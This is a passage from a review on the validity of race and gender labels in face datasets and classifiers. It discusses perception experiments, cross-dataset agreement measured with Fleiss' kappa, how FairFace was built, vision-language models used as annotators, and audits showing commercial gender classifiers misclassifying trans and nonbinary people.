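None of these checks measures how often annotators agree. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, and that agreement with another measure is reassuring only if that measure is sound. For example, agreement between two models' race labels is weak evidence of validity if both models learned from annotators who made the same assumptions.

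### What a photograph can carry

A photograph can show some of a person's phenotype, as well as their gender presentation, clothing and surroundings on one occasion, though shadow and exposure change how dark their skin appears. It does not record their answer on a form, their passport details or their ancestry, and it reveals their identity only if they display it, for instance with a pronoun badge.

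Hanna and colleagues remark that appearance-based race and phenotype in a sense become the same for a computer vision system, because it has access only to what is visible. But hairstyles and clothes are visible too, and experiments show that they affect the race people perceive.

MacLin and Malpass (2001), in *Racial Categorization of Faces*, gave identical, racially ambiguous faces different hair. According to a summary by Tskhay and Rule (2015), people saw the same face as Black with a stereotypically Black hairstyle and as Hispanic with a stereotypically Hispanic one. MacLin and Malpass also found that hair alone produced the usual other-race effect, in which people are worse at recognising faces of another race.

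Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011), in *Looking the Part*, tested whether clothes affect how people classify a face by race. They blended white and Black faces in 13 steps and showed each blend above either a business suit or a janitor's uniform. Participants classified each face as white or Black as quickly as they could. They chose "Black" more often when the face appeared with the uniform, and clothes had a larger effect on more ambiguous faces.

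Clothing had a small effect. Participants classified the most ambiguous face as Black 60 to 70% of the time. The statistical model from the first experiment implies that pairing such a face with a uniform instead of a suit raised the odds of that answer by about 20%, and its probability by roughly four percentage points. Clothing hardly changed the answer for faces near either end of the scale.

In a second experiment, clothes had an effect even when they did not change the answer. Participants moved the cursor from the bottom of the screen to "White" or "Black" in the upper corners. When they chose "White" for a face above a janitor's uniform, the cursor bent slightly towards "Black", as if they had briefly considered that answer. Freeman and colleagues think the clothes bring to mind stereotypes about status, which affect how people interpret the face. Two members of the team, Saperstein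 and Penner, had found a similar pattern among survey interviewers.

A label can also depend on who assigns it. *Ambiguity in Social Categorization* found that people with more implicit racial prejudice were more inclined to classify a racially ambiguous face as African American if it looked hostile, but not if it looked happy. Openly expressed prejudice did not show this link. Two annotators can therefore label the same photograph differently, and one annotator can assign different labels to two photographs of the same person if that person smiles in only one.

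These experiments used faces that researchers had selected or made to be ambiguous, and Freeman and colleagues allowed only two answers. Feliciano's dating photographs are closer to what annotators see, and skin colour mattered most in how observers classified them. With other features held equal, a person with dark skin was 76 percentage points more likely to be classified as Black than one with light skin. People with braided or kinky hair were 30 points less likely to be classified as white than people with mixed hair types, and nose shape made no difference. The model also predicted a 74% chance that observers would disagree about a person with light skin, full lips and braided or kinky hair, or classify them as "other".

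Outside the laboratory, other people's reports of a person's race usually match the person's own. *An Outside View* (Porter, Liebler and Noon, 2016) linked 3.7 million cases from the 2000 and 2010 US censuses in which an outsider, such as a neighbour, had described someone's race and Hispanic origin. The description matched the household's own answer 90% of the time, which is a strong reason not to dismiss observed race as guesswork. But a neighbour may know a person's surname, relatives and accent, so an annotator who sees only a cropped face would probably match less often. The 90% is also an average over a population in which most people's race is not ambiguous.

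A small bias that annotators share can matter more in a dataset than large random errors. If annotators tend to see poorly dressed people as darker or as Black, the race labels partly reflect wealth, and hiring more annotators with the same stereotypes won't remove the bias.

### Choosing the label for the question

The best dimension depends on what a researcher wants to know.

| Question | Suitable label |
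|---|---|
| Do guards watching a shop's cameras follow people of some races more often? | Observed race, from appearance |
| Does a camera underexpose some people's faces? | Skin colour |
| Does a photo app describe its users as they would describe themselves? | Self-reported identity and pronouns |
| Does an image generator show engineers mostly as men? | Perceived gender, or gender presentation |
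| Does an automated gate wrongly stop people whose looks don't fit their passport? | Legal marker together with gender presentation |
| Does a program miss tumours more often in some bodies? | The relevant sex characteristics |

Suppose Robin ticks "Asian" on a form, but a shop guard takes Robin for Latino and follows them round the shop for that reason. If researchers used Robin's self-classification, they would count this as the treatment of an Asian customer and might miss discrimination against people who look Latino. An annotator's guess is a poor substitute for identity, but here it is close to what researchers need to know, which is how Robin looks to the guard. For this, they would need annotators who see people much as the guards do.

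How a person identifies does not affect a camera's exposure. Buolamwini and Gebru gave this as one reason for labelling faces by skin type, since manufacturers had set the default exposure of cameras for lighter skin. Skin colour is the right label for studying that fault, but it does not fully capture racism, which can also depend on accents, names and neighbourhoods. For testing vision systems, Hanna and colleagues support grouping people by phenotype, meaning visible traits such as skin colour, but they warn researchers not to equate it with race.

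If a photo app captions Robin's picture "a man in a suit" and Robin does not identify as a man, the caption is wrong even if every annotator agrees with it. Only Robin can supply the label that would reveal the mistake. A researcher who scraped the picture from the web and cannot contact Robin has no way to learn Robin's gender identity, however many annotators label the picture.

Health research suggests that the choice of what a race label stands for can change a study's findings. In a 2008 study that Feliciano cites, Camara Jones and colleagues found that the race others assigned to people mattered more for their health than the race they identified with. Feliciano concludes that standard surveys, which ask for self-identification, underestimate the health gap between Latinos and white people. A Latino whom others treat as white may have some of the advantages of being white, but the survey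 includes that person's good health in the results for Latinos.

The most thorough recent comparison is *A Roadmap for Inequality Research* (Williams-Baron and Saperstein, 2026). It uses the same 1979 survey of young Americans as Saperstein and Penner, which has four measures of race: a variable from the initial screening interview, self-identification in 1979, self-identification in 2002, and the interviewers' observations over 17 rounds. Researchers using any of these measures have many choices to make, such as whether to count Hispanic as a race or how to treat people with several answers. Williams-Baron and Saperstein tried 29 versions on wages, salaries, unemployment, depression and school discipline, separately for women and men.

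The measure of race that performed best varied with the outcome, gender and the statistical test. Combining two measures pointed to the importance of observed race, which suggests that how others see people plays a part in American inequality beyond how people see themselves.

The screening variable was never the best, although the survey's guide recommends it and many researchers seem to use it. Its column heading doesn't show how it was coded. The variable combines interviewers' observations with the father's race, the language spoken at home and whether the surname appeared on a list of Spanish names. Interviewers had instructions to code people of Filipino descent as Hispanic. The third category, "non-Black, non-Hispanic", covers everyone else, and researchers have often relabelled it "White".

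Williams-Baron and Saperstein think researchers should first work out which measure of race fits their theory, rather than choose whichever best predicts an outcome, since prediction is only one kind of evidence about validity. They leave open whether the four measures all imperfectly capture a person's position in a racial hierarchy or capture different things. If they all capture that position, a mismatch between two labels contains some error, and combining the labels should help. But averaging labels that capture different things would discard information. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require several measures of race, each repeated at three or more points in time.

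### What fairness researchers have meant by race

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined how researchers use race. They started with every paper from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing, and kept those whose abstracts used words such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" and whose text dealt with race. They excluded five short abstracts, which left 60 papers. Abdu then read these line by line, noting how each defined race, how it treated multiracial people and what reasons it gave.

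Of the 60 papers, 24 had no formal racial categories and mentioned race only as an example or discussed it in general terms. Another 12 used a placeholder such as "group A", to be filled in by whoever applied the method. The remaining 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemes. The most common scheme, in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white. Eight papers had more than two races, in nine different combinations, and two papers on computer vision used skin tone. No paper used the exact categories of the US census.

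Four papers each reported results under more than one set of categories. One of them used seven categories in one analysis (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Mixed, White, Other and Unknown), five in another (Black, Mixed, White, Other and Unknown) and two in a third (Black and White). It did not explain why, or say whether the five-category analysis counted Asian and Hispanic people as "Other". Only three of the 24 papers with named categories said how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other" and one excluded them.

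The papers also differed in what they took race to be. In 27 papers it was a characteristic protected by law. Others treated it as social status, as minority membership or as "sensitive", a term from privacy research that few authors defined. Many papers mixed several of these ideas. Only four treated race as personal identity. Not treating it that way may be reasonable in research on discrimination, where other people's perceptions often matter more, but few authors made that argument.

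Only 13 of the 60 papers gave a reason for their choice of categories. Some reasons were good, such as the history of anti-Black racism in the United States. Others were about convenience. Some algorithms could handle only two groups, so the researchers divided people into "White" and "not White". One paper had no data on sensitive characteristics and used the first binary variable in its dataset as a substitute.

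Abdu and colleagues accept that different studies may need different categories, as Roth's scheme would suggest. They object to unexplained choices, because a researcher or a company could pick the grouping that makes a system look fair. The survey is limited to one conference in its early years and to what authors wrote down. Because one person did all the coding, there is also no measure of whether a second reader would have classified the papers the same way.

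Later work suggests that the habit has persisted, though it does not repeat the count. Mickel (2024) writes in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* that researchers still pay little attention to justifying their racial categories, and even less to how a category's meaning changes with the context of a dataset or model. Sociologists are not necessarily more careful. When Williams-Baron and Saperstein reviewed studies based on the 1979 survey, they often had to guess which of the four measures a study had used from the number of racial categories in its results.

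## Race labels and how far datasets agree on them

The label "Asian" can cover different people in different datasets. One dataset may include Filipinos and another leave them out, or annotators may have drawn the line between "Asian" and "white" in different places. A developer who closes a model's performance gap between Asian and white faces on one dataset may therefore still find a gap on another.

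Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, measured how far the race labels in four datasets agree. They trained a program on each dataset and compared the programs, because the datasets mostly show different people and they could not compare the labels face by face.

### Training a program to copy a dataset's labels

A program that reproduces a dataset's race labels has roughly learned the rules its annotators followed, including ones they could not have put into words. Researchers can show the same face to several programs, each trained on a different dataset, and see whether the labels match. Khan and Fu took this idea from Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who used it in 2011 to compare datasets of everyday objects.

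| Dataset | Source of the pictures | Faces used | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Flickr | 71,781 | 71,781 |
| BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild) | VGGFace2, a face recognition dataset | 20,000 | 800 |
| RFW (Racial Faces in-the-Wild) | MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of celebrities | 40,573 | 11,400 |
| LAOFIW (Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild) | Web searches | 9,906 | 9,906 |

All four datasets have the categories Black, white, Asian and South Asian, though some call the last one "Indian". To fit FairFace to these categories, Khan and Fu merged its East Asian and Southeast Asian faces and left out its Latino and Middle Eastern ones. Their results therefore cover only the categories the datasets share, and probably overstate how well such labels would agree on a whole population.

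They rotated and scaled every face to put the eyes in the same place, so the classifiers could not rely on how a picture was framed. They then trained the same kind of classifier, a 50-layer neural network, on 80% of each dataset and held back the rest for testing. The table gives the share of faces on which each classifier matched the dataset's own label.

| Trained on | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average on the other three |
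|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 0.903 | 0.641 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.722 |
| FairFace | 0.779 | 0.857 | 0.782 | 0.870 | 0.810 |
| LAOFIW | 0.830 | 0.644 | 0.809 | 0.820 | 0.765 |
| RFW | 0.895 | 0.748 | 0.781 | 0.930 | 0.808 |

Random guessing among four equally common categories would give 0.25, so the datasets have a lot in common. But the BFW classifier's score falls from 0.903 on its own data to 0.722 on the others, where its predictions differ from more than a quarter of the labels.

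Some of that drop has causes other than disagreement about race. The other three classifiers did worst on FairFace, and even the FairFace classifier did slightly better on RFW than on FairFace. FairFace's ordinary Flickr pictures may be harder to classify than photographs of celebrities. The BFW classifier was also trained on only 800 people. LAOFIW has half as many pictures as BFW but twelve times as many people, and its classifier lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar data. Khan and Fu conclude that the number of people in a dataset matters much more than the number of pictures.

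### Conflicting rules or unfamiliar faces

A classifier trained on one dataset can make errors on another because the annotators of the two datasets followed conflicting rules, so that one group would call a certain face Asian and the other South Asian. It can also make errors because its training data had no similar faces, in which case its answer is little better than a guess.

To tell these apart, Khan and Fu needed a measure of agreement that does not depend on a correct answer. They used Fleiss' kappa:

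κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of classifiers that agree on a face, averaged over all the faces. If three of four classifiers label a face "white" and one labels it "Asian", three of the six possible pairs agree, so the face scores 0.5. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated as the sum of the squares of each category's share of the labels. With four equally common categories, Pₑ is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If P is 0.85, kappa is then (0.85 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.8. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

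Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts, keeping all pictures of a person in the same part, and trained a classifier on each part. They ran the three classifiers on the other datasets and compared their agreement (kappa) with that of the four original classifiers on the same faces. They reasoned that if unfamiliar faces caused the disagreement, classifiers trained on a third of the data should agree less. If conflicting rules caused it, the three should agree more, because their labels came from the same annotation process.

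| Faces classified | Four original classifiers | Three from BFW | Three from FairFace | Three from LAOFIW | Three from RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 0.673 | – | 0.700 | 0.626 | 0.823 |
| FairFace | 0.549 | 0.615 | – | 0.485 | 0.689 |
| LAOFIW | 0.709 | 0.754 | 0.819 | – | 0.754 |
| RFW | 0.727 | 0.774 | 0.828 | 0.636 | – |

For BFW, FairFace and RFW, classifiers trained on different thirds of the same dataset agreed with each other more than the four original classifiers did, on every dataset. LAOFIW was the exception, with lower agreement on all three. The cause may be too little training data, since each third of LAOFIW has only about 3,300 faces, or inconsistent labels.

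This result could come from differences in the pictures as well as from conflicting rules, which is Khan and Fu's explanation. The three parts of a dataset share both a source of pictures and a set of rules. Three classifiers trained on celebrities have examples of the same kinds of people and lack examples of the same others, so they may all make the same wrong guess about a farmer from the Ethiopian highlands. They would then agree with each other even if the annotators of every dataset followed the same rules. The four original classifiers also include the one from LAOFIW, which probably lowers their score. Having the annotators of all four datasets label the same faces would give more convincing evidence.

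### The people and categories behind the disagreement

The classifiers' disagreements could come from flaws in individual pictures, such as blur or deep shadow, or they could recur for the same people. BFW and RFW have several pictures of each person, so Khan and Fu could test which was true. They calculated each person's label homogeneity, the share of all predictions that match the person's most common predicted category. For example, if four classifiers each label 25 photos of a man and 90 of the 100 predictions are "white", his label homogeneity is 0.9.

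Every category had many people with very high scores and a substantial number with low ones. The classifiers therefore disagree about certain people across many pictures of them, which bad photographs alone would not explain. People labelled Black had much higher scores than people labelled white or South Asian.

Different kinds of disagreement can produce the same label homogeneity score. A woman's score is 0.5 if two classifiers label her "white" in every picture and the other two label her "South Asian" in every picture. It can also be 0.5 if every classifier's label changes from one picture to the next. Only the first pattern would suggest that the datasets follow different rules.

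Khan and Fu also calculated kappa separately for the faces in each category.

| Category | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

The order of the averages does not hold in every dataset. In BFW and LAOFIW, the classifiers agreed most on Asian faces. White has the lowest average because of low scores in BFW and FairFace, but in the other two datasets it scores well above South Asian.

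The highest figure, 0.90 for Black faces in RFW, may partly reflect how that dataset was made. Mei Wang and colleagues built it by using the commercial program Face++ to find Black and white celebrities, and dropped people whose pictures it did not mostly assign to one race. Removing the most ambiguous people makes a dataset look more consistent. But white celebrities went through the same filter and their kappa was only 0.73, so the filter can't be the whole explanation.

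### Does high agreement mean a stereotype?

Khan and Fu suspect that the four classifiers' agreement of 0.78 on Black faces is a bad sign. They think the datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces, so all four classifiers have learned the same stereotype, while the white and South Asian faces are more varied.

Researchers collected 298 faces by hand from eight ethnic groups. From the region associated with each racial category, they chose two groups that live far apart.

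| Associated category | Ethnic group | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Black | Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| White | Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| White | Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Asian | Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Asian | Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| South Asian | Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| South Asian | Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

In each pair, the classifiers agreed far more on one group than on the other. For the African pair, Khan and Fu point out that most of the African diaspora in the United States comes from West and Central Africa. If the datasets lean towards American pictures, they will contain many faces like those of Gambians and few like those of Ethiopians. Among people labelled white, the classifiers were most likely to agree on those who were blond. Khan and Fu accept that this has an innocent explanation, because blond hair is rare outside northern Europe and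 so is good evidence of where someone comes from. They find it harder to see why Koreans should be more recognisably Asian than Filipinos.

If they are right, a dataset with equal numbers of Black, white, Asian and South Asian faces can still leave out whole ethnic groups. An error rate for "Black faces" would be little guide to how often a system makes errors on Ethiopian faces.

However, with samples of only 27 to 49 faces, chance could easily change the order of Ethiopians, Sardinians and Filipinos, though it is unlikely to account for a gap as wide as the one between Gambians and Ethiopians. The pictures also came from different sources. Khan and Fu used lists of public figures such as athletes and politicians, photographs of ethnic festivals, and travel photographs, but don't report how many pictures of each group came from each. If the Gambians were mostly footballers facing the camera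 and the Ethiopians mostly people in headdresses in bright sun, those differences in the photographs could explain part of the gap.

The short list of categories may matter too. The Baloch live mainly where Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan meet, and none of the four labels is "Middle Eastern", so a low kappa for them may only mean that no label fits them well. Khan and Fu similarly note that it is unclear where hundreds of millions of people in the Middle East and North Africa belong.

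The correction for chance can also make kappa misleading when almost every answer is the same. Suppose that 107 of the 108 predictions for the 27 Icelanders are "white" and one is something else. P is then about 0.98. If Pₑ is calculated from these predictions alone, it is also about 0.98, because almost all of them are "white". Kappa then comes out slightly below 0, which indicates agreement no better than chance, even though the predictions agree almost perfectly.

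The published figure for Icelanders is 0.94, so Khan and Fu presumably calculated chance agreement (Pₑ) differently, though they do not say how. If they treated the four categories as equally likely, their kappas mean that two classifiers agreed on about 92% of Gambian faces, 69% of Ethiopian ones and 51% of Balochi ones, and the groups can fairly be compared. If Pₑ varied from group to group, some of the differences would reflect how unevenly the classifiers used the four answers. The same doubt applies to the comparison between Black and white faces.

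In Feliciano's study of dating profiles, human observers agreed most about people who identified as Black, although nobody had picked the photographs for a face dataset. This suggests the agreement may come from how Americans use the word "Black". Feliciano proposes a "dark-skin rule" that observers see almost anyone with dark skin as Black, regardless of their other features. The datasets could be reproducing that rule, which would explain their agreement without a narrow selection of faces.

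But the parallel is only partial. The same observers agreed nearly as often about white daters, while Khan and Fu's classifiers agreed least on white faces. The daters also lived around four American cities, so we can't tell from the study how often observers would agree about Ethiopians. Khan and Fu cite research by Edward Telles in Brazil, where observers were more consistent about lighter-skinned people than about darker-skinned ones, so dark-skinned faces are not easier to classify everywhere. How well people agree on a face's race seems to depend on the racial system they grew up with.

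The stereotype explanation is plausible, then, but Khan and Fu have not established it. Counting the Ethiopians in the four datasets would be an obvious check, but the labels are no more specific than "Black", so they can't be used for the count.

### How FairFace arrived at its races

Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace to correct the surplus of white faces in earlier datasets, and they made decisions that shaped its racial mix before the main labeling began. They first had workers label 7,125 faces drawn at random from the Flickr collection, and used the labels to estimate the racial mix of the pictures from each country. They then adjusted how many pictures they took from each country, and stopped taking pictures from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces.

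This made the dataset much more even, but it also linked race to where the pictures were taken. For example, many of the Southeast Asian faces probably come from pictures taken in Southeast Asia, and relatively few from pictures of Vietnamese families in California. A program trained on the dataset may learn about the setting as well as the face.

Kärkkäinen and Joo rejected skin colour as a substitute for race, partly because it varies with lighting and over time. In their measurements, it did not separate East Asian from white faces. They also defended their longer list of races as fairer, calling the absence of major groups such as Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people from datasets "a strong form of discrimination".

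Kärkkäinen and Joo's own results raise doubts about whether annotators can recognize all seven groups. They ran the FairFace model on new pictures from Twitter, news outlets and protests, which crowdworkers had also labelled. On average, the model matched the workers' label for 93% of white faces, 82% of Black, 76% of East Asian, 74% of Middle Eastern, 61% of Indian, 38% of Southeast Asian and 25% of Latino faces. They had called Latino a race "which can be judged from the facial appearance", but either their model or the workers could not judge it reliably.

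People have similar trouble labeling the race of artificial faces. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men* (2026), raters labeled faces that image generators had been told to make as members of a particular race. Their labels matched the intended race for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of white faces. But they called the intended Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and were almost equally likely to call the intended Latino faces Latino or Middle Eastern. The generators may have depicted these two groups poorly, since they can only draw on the images associated with each race term in their training data.

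Some researchers have dealt with the problem by using fewer categories. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) reduced FairFace's seven races to three: Black, white, and neither. This removes most of the confusion, but puts Koreans, Mexicans and Iraqis in the same group. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) instead proposes labels that allow for degrees. FairFace's original categories are still spreading because researchers use its model to label other datasets, as in *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026).

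### Who does the labelling

Kärkkäinen and Joo do not report who their workers were. This matters because people do not all see race the same way in ambiguous faces.

Duke Today's *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn’t Always So Black and White* (2023) describes a study by Analia Albuja and colleagues of 215 children in the Chicago area and their parents. Each participant saw a multiracial face and decided whether it looked more like a white face or a Black face shown below it. White and Black children both more often chose the face from outside their own group. Biracial children chose the white face more often, but by a smaller margin than Black children did. Parents tended to follow the same pattern.

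Majority voting can widen such differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that white annotators label a face Black 60% of the time and Black annotators 40%. If three annotators vote independently, the majority label is "Black" about 65% of the time when all three are white and about 35% when all three are Black. The gap grows from 20 points to 30, and the finished dataset would contain only a single label, with no sign of disagreement.

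In Feliciano's study, observers were no more or less likely to place daters in their own group, and the chance that a dater was classified as Black did not depend on who the observers were. But as the share of Black observers rose from 0% to 60%, the predicted chance of a mixed, other or disputed classification rose from 8% to 19%. The observers' gender made a larger difference. The model predicts that an all-male group of observers would classify 45% of daters as Latino, and an all-female group only 20%. These estimates are uncertain because only five of the 29 observers were men and few were Black.

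*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) found that pairs of crowdworkers from different self-reported groups did not disagree systematically more than pairs from the same group. However, the workers were labelling skin colour and gender, not race, and 77% of them were white. Skin colour may be easier to agree on because annotators can compare it with a scale.

Together, these studies suggest that an annotator's background matters little for most faces and more for ambiguous ones. Those are also the faces where Khan and Fu's classifiers would be expected to differ.

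### Vision-language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take an image and a question and produce a text answer, to label race. Their performance depends largely on the list of races used.

*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) tested foundation models on VMER, a dataset that sorts faces into four broad ethnic classes. It used the models to turn each face into a set of numbers and trained a simple classifier on those numbers. The best combination matched the dataset's label 95.84% of the time. VMER puts white and Latino people in a single class, which avoids one of the hardest distinctions in FairFace.

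Scores are much lower with FairFace's seven races. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested models on about 2,000 FairFace faces, with equal numbers for each race and gender. They compared models that write an answer word by word with newer "diffusion" models, which fill in the whole answer over several steps. InternVL2.5-8B scored highest, at 69.32%. All the models had difficulty with Latino and Southeast Asian faces, and MMaDA-MixCoT labeled none of these faces correctly when it saw only a tightly cropped face. These small, freely available models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores don't show what the leading systems could do.

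Atabuzzaman and Thomas treat these scores as agreement with FairFace's perceived labels, not with anyone's identity, but they argue that ambiguous labels cannot explain all the errors. Two of the models, LaViDa-Dream and LaViDa-LLaDA, shared a training process and an image-processing component but were built on different language models. LaViDa-Dream classified 84% of Southeast Asian faces and 63% of Latino faces as East Asian, while LaViDa-LLaDA tended to favor the Indian and white categories. Both were tested on the same faces with the same labels, so the difference must come from the models.

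The background of a picture also affected the answers. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas used a looser crop that showed more of the scene, MMaDA-MixCoT's overall score rose by nearly 14 points, to just over 23%, and its score on East Asian faces rose by 24 points. Street signs or buildings might reveal where a picture was taken. In a dataset that ties race to country, as FairFace probably does, such clues would improve a model's score without making it better at recognising which race people see in a face.

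To label race in the LAION-400M web images, Girrbach and colleagues used several models and kept only the answers the models shared, a common safeguard. They found training images for their classifier by searching captions for words associated with each race or ethnicity. In their human check, agreement on a two-rater version of kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and an annotator, compared with 0.654 between the two annotators.

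The classifier therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. This makes it reasonable to use the classifier to describe how people in a huge collection look to others, but gives much less reason to trust any single label, since two people whose agreement has a kappa of 0.654 still disagree often. The classifier and the humans also tended to confuse the same groups, such as East Asian with Southeast Asian.

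Models can also assign race without seeing a face. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Flash the names and cities of 1,000 local elected officials in the United States. Its answers matched the officials' verified race 90.4% of the time, more often than an earlier method that combined names with photographs. Answering "white" every time would have been correct for about 65% of the officials. Gemini may also have recognised some of them from its training data, but if memory alone explained its accuracy, its lead over a standard method based on surnames and addresses would have been larger for these officials than for ordinary voters, and it was smaller. A surname carries information about family and ancestry that a face may not show, so a label based on a name is a poor record of how a stranger would see the person.

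## Gender labels with two categories and the people they misclassify

Datasets vary in their number of race categories, but most that record gender use the same two categories. Labels from annotators and models also agree far more often on gender than on race. This high agreement mainly reflects the many people who look conventionally feminine or masculine. It is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for people whose looks don't match the convention, and no evidence that they are accurate for people who are neither women nor men.

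### How two classes became the standard

Automatic gender recognition is a branch of face analysis that assigns a gender to someone from a photograph or video. Researchers have worked on it since about 1990 and proposed many uses. A program could search a database of faces faster by skipping everyone of the other gender. A billboard could advertise cars to men and dresses to women, and a camera outside a changing room could alert a guard when someone of the "wrong" gender went in. In all of these uses, the system has to assign a gender to a stranger quickly, without asking them.

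Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, argues that the field adopted a traditional Western view of gender as binary (everyone is either a man or a woman), immutable (nobody can move from one category to the other) and physiological (visible features of the body determine it). Keyes contrasts this view with sociological research that found that people judge each other's gender partly by posture, dress and voice, and then justify the judgement by pointing to the body.

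To find out how common the three assumptions were, Keyes searched the archives of seven leading journals and conferences and found 58 papers, published between 1995 and 2017. Some developed gender recognition, while others used it only to test a more general method. The table gives the share of papers that relied on each assumption, explicitly or implicitly.

| Type of paper | Papers | Binary | Immutable | Physiological |
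|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on gender | 28 | 92.9% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| Gender only as a test case | 30 | 96.7% | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All | 58 | 94.8% | 72.4% | 60.3% |

The first figure is the most reliable because a paper that offers only the labels "male" and "female" clearly treats gender as binary. Judging whether papers treated gender as immutable took more interpretation because few discussed it. In one, the researchers wrote that they suspected a picture tagged as female was of "a man in a wig". Another listed gender, age and race as "biological traits", which Keyes takes to mean traits that people cannot choose to change. That reading is plausible but not the only one. Most of the papers that Keyes did not count under an assumption did not discuss it. Some papers that did not rely on the body relied on other stereotypes, such as the idea that people with moustaches rarely wear lipstick.

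Researchers can design a dataset as if gender were binary and fixed without believing that it is. A single "gender" column with two possible values and no date cannot record a third answer or a change over time.

Keyes also reviewed 12 studies that used gender recognition software as a research tool, mostly to study social networks. None mentioned trans people or questioned the software's categories. One compared the software's labels with gendered words in people's Twitter biographies, such as "husband" or "mom". The two matched for 82% of 2,433 women and 86% of 2,033 men. Most of these people were presumably not trans, so the software misclassified many people who aren't trans too, although some mismatches may have come from profile pictures that showed someone else.

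### An audit with Instagram photographs

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) began by examining ten commercial services, eight of which returned a gender. Seven used "male" and "female" or their initials. The eighth, from the start-up Clarifai, returned "masculine" or "feminine" under the heading "gender appearance".

Several services gave a confidence score with each gender label, and the score never fell below 0.5. If two scores have to add up to 1, the higher one is always at least 0.5, however unclear the picture. For a photograph of a young woman next to a statue, Clarifai's scores were 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A customer who saved only the higher-scoring label couldn't tell that the two scores were almost equal.

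The companies could have designed this differently. Many of them also sold image labelling, which attaches any number of words to a picture and scores each one separately. Clarifai's labelling tool gave the same photograph both "boy" (0.91) and "girl" (0.904).

For the main test, Scheuerman and colleagues collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer (used by people who reject conventional gender categories) and #agender (used by people who have no gender). They kept only clear pictures of a single face that was at least three-quarters visible, so poor photographs are unlikely to explain much of the result. They ran the pictures through four services, counting "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman and "male" as correct for #man and #transman.

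| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

On average, the services misclassified 2.4% of the #man photographs and 29.5% of the #transman ones. With 350 photographs per hashtag, that gap is too large to be due to chance. Some of the #man photographs may show trans men, since many trans men simply call themselves men. If this had any effect, the true gap between trans men and cisgender men (men assigned male at birth) would be slightly larger than the measured one.

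The remaining 1,050 photographs showed people tagged #nonbinary, #genderqueer or #agender. The services could only label them "male" or "female", and Scheuerman and colleagues counted either answer as wrong, so the accuracy was 0% by definition. More training pictures would not have raised it, because neither available label was correct. Three services classified an #agender person wearing a T-shirt that read "not cis" as male, and Amazon classified them as female.

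Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies' training data contained few trans people, or only those who looked conventionally masculine or feminine, but they could not inspect the data. Another explanation may be that some people post under #transman before or soon after they begin to transition, when strangers might also have taken them for women. Human annotators did not label the same pictures, so the study cannot show whether the services did worse than people would have. It measured how often the services contradicted what people said about themselves, which is the relevant comparison for an app that addresses its users as "sir" or "madam".

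Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that a correct classification could please a trans user. But three of the services classified a photograph of one trans woman as male. She had written about spending an hour getting ready, only for a shop assistant to call her "sir". Interviews with trans people have examined this kind of harm more directly.

### Which companies stopped classifying gender

Two of the four companies, IBM and Microsoft, have since stopped selling gender classification. Google's service had no gender classifier in 2019, but its image labelling tool gave the label "lady" to a trans man with long hair, eyeliner and red lipstick. In February 2020 Google told developers that the tool would replace labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person" because nobody can infer gender from appearance.

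Amazon and Clarifai continued to label gender. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested both services on pictures of people with and without Down syndrome. Each correctly classified the gender of males with the condition in 85% of pictures, compared with 94% at Amazon and 97% at Clarifai for males without it. Down syndrome affects the shape of the face, so these errors fit Keyes's argument that the problem starts with treating certain bodies as the standard for a gender.

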